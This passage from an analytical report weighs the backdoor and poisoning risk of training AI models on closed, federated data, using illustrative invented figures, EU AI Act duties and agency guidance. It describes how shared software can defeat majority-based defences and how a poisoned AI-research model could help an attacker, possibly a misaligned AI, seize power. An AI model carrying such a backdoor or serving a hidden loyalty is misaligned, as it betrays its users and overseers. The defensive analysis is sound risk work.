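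The answers to these questions can go into a simple calculation. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the closed data would earn a developer $5m more than the best open substitute, and a successful backdoor would cost $200m. The data is worth using if the extra chance of a backdoor is below

5 / 200 = 2.5%

If there are n contributors and each has an independent chance p of planting a backdoor, the chance that at least one succeeds is

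P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p combines the chance that a contributor attacks, or that somebody attacks through it, with the chance that the attack works. If 2% of contributors would attack and a quarter of the attacks would work, p would be 0.5%. The expected net gain is then

G − D − P · L

where G is the value of the data, D is the cost of any additional defence, and L is the loss from a backdoor.

| Contributors | Chance of a backdoor | Expected loss | Expected net gain |
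|---|---|---|---|
| Five vetted companies, 0.5% each | 2.5% | $4.95m | $0.05m |
| The same five, with a $1m defence that halves the risk | 1.2% | $2.5m | $1.5m |
| A thousand anonymous contributors, 0.1% each | 63% | $126m | −$121m |

Without the extra defence, the five companies barely break even. The defence costs a fifth of the value of the data but is worth buying, because it reduces expected losses by about $2.5m. Any $1m defence would pay for itself here if it lowered the risk by more than half a percentage point.

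Using data from the thousand contributors is a bad bet, even though each contributor is only a fifth as likely to plant a backdoor as one of the companies. Halving the risk would still leave an expected loss of about $63m. To break even without further spending, the developer would have to reduce the chance that any given contributor plants a backdoor to about 1 in 40,000.

That may be possible in a large network. With norm clipping, a single contributor among a thousand may have almost no chance of planting a backdoor alone, so 0.1% could be far too pessimistic. The main danger would then be one attacker controlling many contributors. The developer would have to estimate the chance of that directly, because multiplying a per-contributor risk by the number of contributors would be misleading.

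### Where the calculation is weak

The result for the five companies depends on a probability that nobody knows. Without the extra defence, the expected net gain is $2.5m if the probability is 0.25% for each company, but at 1% the developer should expect to lose $4.8m. Developers don't yet have enough experience to tell these cases apart. To be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.5%, a developer would need records of about 600 similar contributors with no successful backdoors, and would have to be sure it hadn't missed any.

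The formula also assumes that contributors fail independently, which is doubtful if they all run the same training software. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker has compromised that software, in addition to the separate risks from the five companies, the total risk rises to 3.5%, and the expected net gain of $0.05m becomes an expected loss of $1.9m. Vetting the companies more carefully wouldn't remove the risk from the shared software.

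Shared software can also defeat defences that rely on an honest majority. If each of the five contributors has an independent 0.5% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least three are is about 1 in 800,000. But if the software they share is compromised, all five could send bad updates at once, and the attackers would control the median. A developer that relies on a majority should therefore worry more about what the contributors have in common than about any one of them.

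The largest losses are the hardest to estimate. The $200m figure is meant to be the average cost of a successful backdoor. If 1% of backdoors caused $50bn of damage and the rest caused $200m each, the average would be about $700m, and the break-even risk would fall from 2.5% to 0.7%. No developer has the evidence to say whether the true share is closer to 0.1% or 5%.

A company may also leave harm that it wouldn't have to pay for out of its calculation. If it has $150 million and a backdoor causes $50 billion of damage, its owners lose $150 million and other people bear almost all of the damage. Counting only the company's own losses therefore makes the data look more attractive than it is for society. Vassilev and colleagues avoid recommending an acceptable level of risk because they think it depends heavily on the application.

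The developer can still use the calculation to find out which guess matters most. If the decision changes when p doubles, as it does here, the developer should spend money on reducing p or choose another way to use the data.

### What could the developer do instead?

The owner could let a few cleared reviewers read and filter the data under a confidentiality agreement. This would take both sides time and make the data less secret. It would suit a set of 20,000 drug structures, especially if the reviewers were independent chemists with no ties to a rival company, but not private messages on millions of phones. In the trial by OpenMined and EleutherAI, the owner ran the outsiders' queries itself, which kept more of the data secret but left the owner in control of the results.

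An owner could also use its real records to train a generator and give the developer synthetic records that resemble them. The developer can read, filter and permanently store these. The main drawback is likely to be lower accuracy on rare cases, because a generator that protects patients must not reproduce any one person's record and may therefore leave out a disease found in only three patients. Synthetic data can also be poisoned, because a dishonest owner could use the generator to produce harmless-looking records like those in the Phantom Transfer experiments.

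Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, the system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. OWASP calls this attractive because training or fine-tuning a language model is expensive and difficult. A poisoned document affects only the answers that use it, and the owner can remove its influence by deleting it. But OWASP warns that the collection controls the model's behaviour much as training data does, and needs the same protection.

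The developer gives up whatever the model could have learned from the documents as a whole. Retrieval works well for questions such as which dose a hospital's guidelines recommend. It helps much less with predicting how an unfamiliar molecule will bind, because the answer isn't in any one document.

A developer could also train a separate model for the contributors only, and give everyone else a version trained on open data. This confines the harm to organisations that knowingly accepted the risk. But it also denies everyone else the improvement, and the contributors can still attack one another.

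In a stricter version, each contributor trains its own model and the models vote. OWASP recommends a similar method, which splits the training data at random and ignores a model whose answers differ from the others'. With five contributors, one poisoned model can't change a yes-or-no answer that the other four agree on, but it can decide the answer when they split evenly. The contributors lose much of the benefit of pooling their data, because each model learns from only one contributor's data.

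The safest option for the model is to use closed data only for evaluation. The developer sends a finished model to the owners, who test it on their records and return the scores. A dishonest owner can lie about the scores but can't change the model's parameters. If the developer uses the scores to choose among 16 versions, the choice carries only log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, while a training update may contain millions of numbers. An attacker could still use a false score to favour a version that somebody else had backdoored.

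A developer that uses the data only for evaluation gets none of the benefit of training on it. But evaluation can show how well a model trained on open data already works for the data's owners, which the developer needs to know before it considers anything riskier.

### What does European law require?

The EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, such as some systems used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to examine where the data came from, how it was prepared and labelled, possible biases, and any gaps that would prevent compliance. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". These rules therefore still apply if a developer uses closed data only for testing.

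These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for those covered through EU product-safety law, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council law that changed the dates, gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as reasons for easing the timetable. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026.

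Some projects may fall outside the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows an exemption for models that organisations develop and use solely for scientific research and development. A drug company's internal model for predicting molecular structures might qualify, but a hospital's diagnostic system would not.

Article 10 doesn't require the developer's staff to read every record. Hospitals could agree on common rules, check their own data and report the results. The Act also allows developers to meet the quality requirements with a combination of datasets, which suits federated learning. For example, data from a children's hospital can't represent adult patients, but it can be part of a representative combination.

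Some of the required checks work well without exposing the records. Each hospital can count its patients by age and sex, and secure aggregation can add up the counts. Bias is harder to check, because a problem may be visible only in the combined results. If 40 hospitals each have five patients from a minority group, none has enough cases to notice that the model works badly for them, but the 200 cases together might show it.

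Showing that closed data is free of errors is much harder, because the developer has only the hospital's word for its diagnoses. The data need only be free of errors "to the best extent possible," but it isn't clear whether a regulator would accept the hospital's assurance as meeting that standard when an independent doctor could have examined a sample.

The 2026 amendments don't solve this problem. They extend an existing permission to process sensitive personal data, such as health records, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The permission doesn't require a hospital to share its records, and it concerns bias rather than poisoning.

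The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the wording from before the July amendments. Under that wording, high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning.

These terms don't fit federated learning well. The Act uses "model poisoning" for tampering with pre-trained components, whereas researchers also use it for malicious updates. A contributor has permission to take part, so a lawyer could dispute whether it is an unauthorised third party. The article's broader requirement for appropriate cybersecurity probably covers such attacks, and a developer would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

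Article 15 gives developers more freedom in how to comply than a duty to inspect the data would. Clipping, limited permissions and tests of the finished model could all count as appropriate measures. A developer that chose secure aggregation would still have to explain how it would detect an attack without seeing the individual updates.

### What does official guidance recommend?

The agencies' 2025 data sheet advises organisations to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, sign it digitally, and keep it in a database that records every change. If the database fails a security check at the start of a training run, the sheet advises them to stop the run and investigate. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists the sheet's main audience as defence contractors,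 owners of national security systems, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

A developer can't do any of this directly with data it never receives. Yet the agencies also recommend federated learning and multi-party computation for protecting privacy. A developer can follow both pieces of advice only if contributors do the checks and keep the records themselves, so the developer still has to trust the contributors.

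The agencies also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. Because the certificate covers only known problems, an honest hospital could sign it without realising that somebody had tampered with a public dataset it used. The certificate still gives the hospital a reason to check its data and helps establish later who is responsible.

Some of the sheet's other advice is weak against backdoors. The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but this made little difference in the later 250-document experiment. They also say that sudden changes in a model's performance are more likely to indicate an attack than gradual ones, but a carefully designed backdoor may cause neither kind of change.

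NIST's taxonomy is also voluntary, and it is more cautious about what defences can achieve. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that clipping and differential privacy only partly prevent model poisoning and usually reduce accuracy. They also note that filtering training data works better against attacks that poison a large share of it than against stealthier ones.

OWASP says federated learning makes it less likely that all the data will leak at once but more likely that some of it will. It also says a large network of contributors gives attackers more opportunities for poisoning, so it calls for additional controls against poisoning wherever developers use the method. OWASP reports that ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, don't yet have a standard covering federated learning, so a developer can't buy a system that meets one.

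### Should a highly capable model have a complete training record?

The case for using closed data is strongest for narrow models whose answers people check. A wrong prediction from a drug-discovery model may waste months of work, but chemists will test the molecule long before a patient takes it. If developers refuse to train on private data, some useful drugs might arrive later or not at all. A developer can reasonably accept the risk when there are only a few vetted contributors, the defences are good and the measured gain is large.

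The same reasoning doesn't work for a general model that can do AI research. Forethought's note on secret loyalties argues that poisoning could become catastrophic once models are as good at this research as human experts. The author worries that a poisoned model could help an attacker seize power. The attacker might be a foreign government, an employee, a misaligned AI system or some combination of them.

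No company can reliably estimate the cost of the worst outcome. Suppose, again with invented figures, that closed data would earn $100m and the worst outcome would cost $1 trillion. The break-even risk is then 1 in 10,000, and no test described so far could show that the real risk was lower. Even a developer that thought the risk was remote would have little reason to take it for a modest improvement.

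For these models, the developer should keep a complete, searchable, tamper-proof record of everything that changes the parameters. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises developers to treat the integrity of the whole training process as a security problem, and to trust nobody with access by default, including executives. Accepting updates computed from data that nobody at the company can examine would be inconsistent with that advice.

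A record is of little use unless somebody searches it. OWASP similarly says that a list of a system's components blocks nothing until an organisation builds a check that uses it. But being able to go back to the data could matter a great deal for a model that helps to train its successors.

Having contributors keep their own fingerprinted data would be a sensible minimum for a narrow model. It is too weak for a highly capable one, because a contributor suspected of an attack would also be the one keeping the evidence.

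A developer can still get some of the benefit by training a separate, narrow model on the closed data and letting the general model query it. A chemistry model, for example, could return only a predicted shape or binding strength. A backdoor in it could produce a wrong prediction, but the closed data would never change the general model's parameters. The general model would not learn chemistry from the private structures, and it might use the predictions less well than a model trained on all the data together. These drawbacks are worth accepting for a model that can do AI research.
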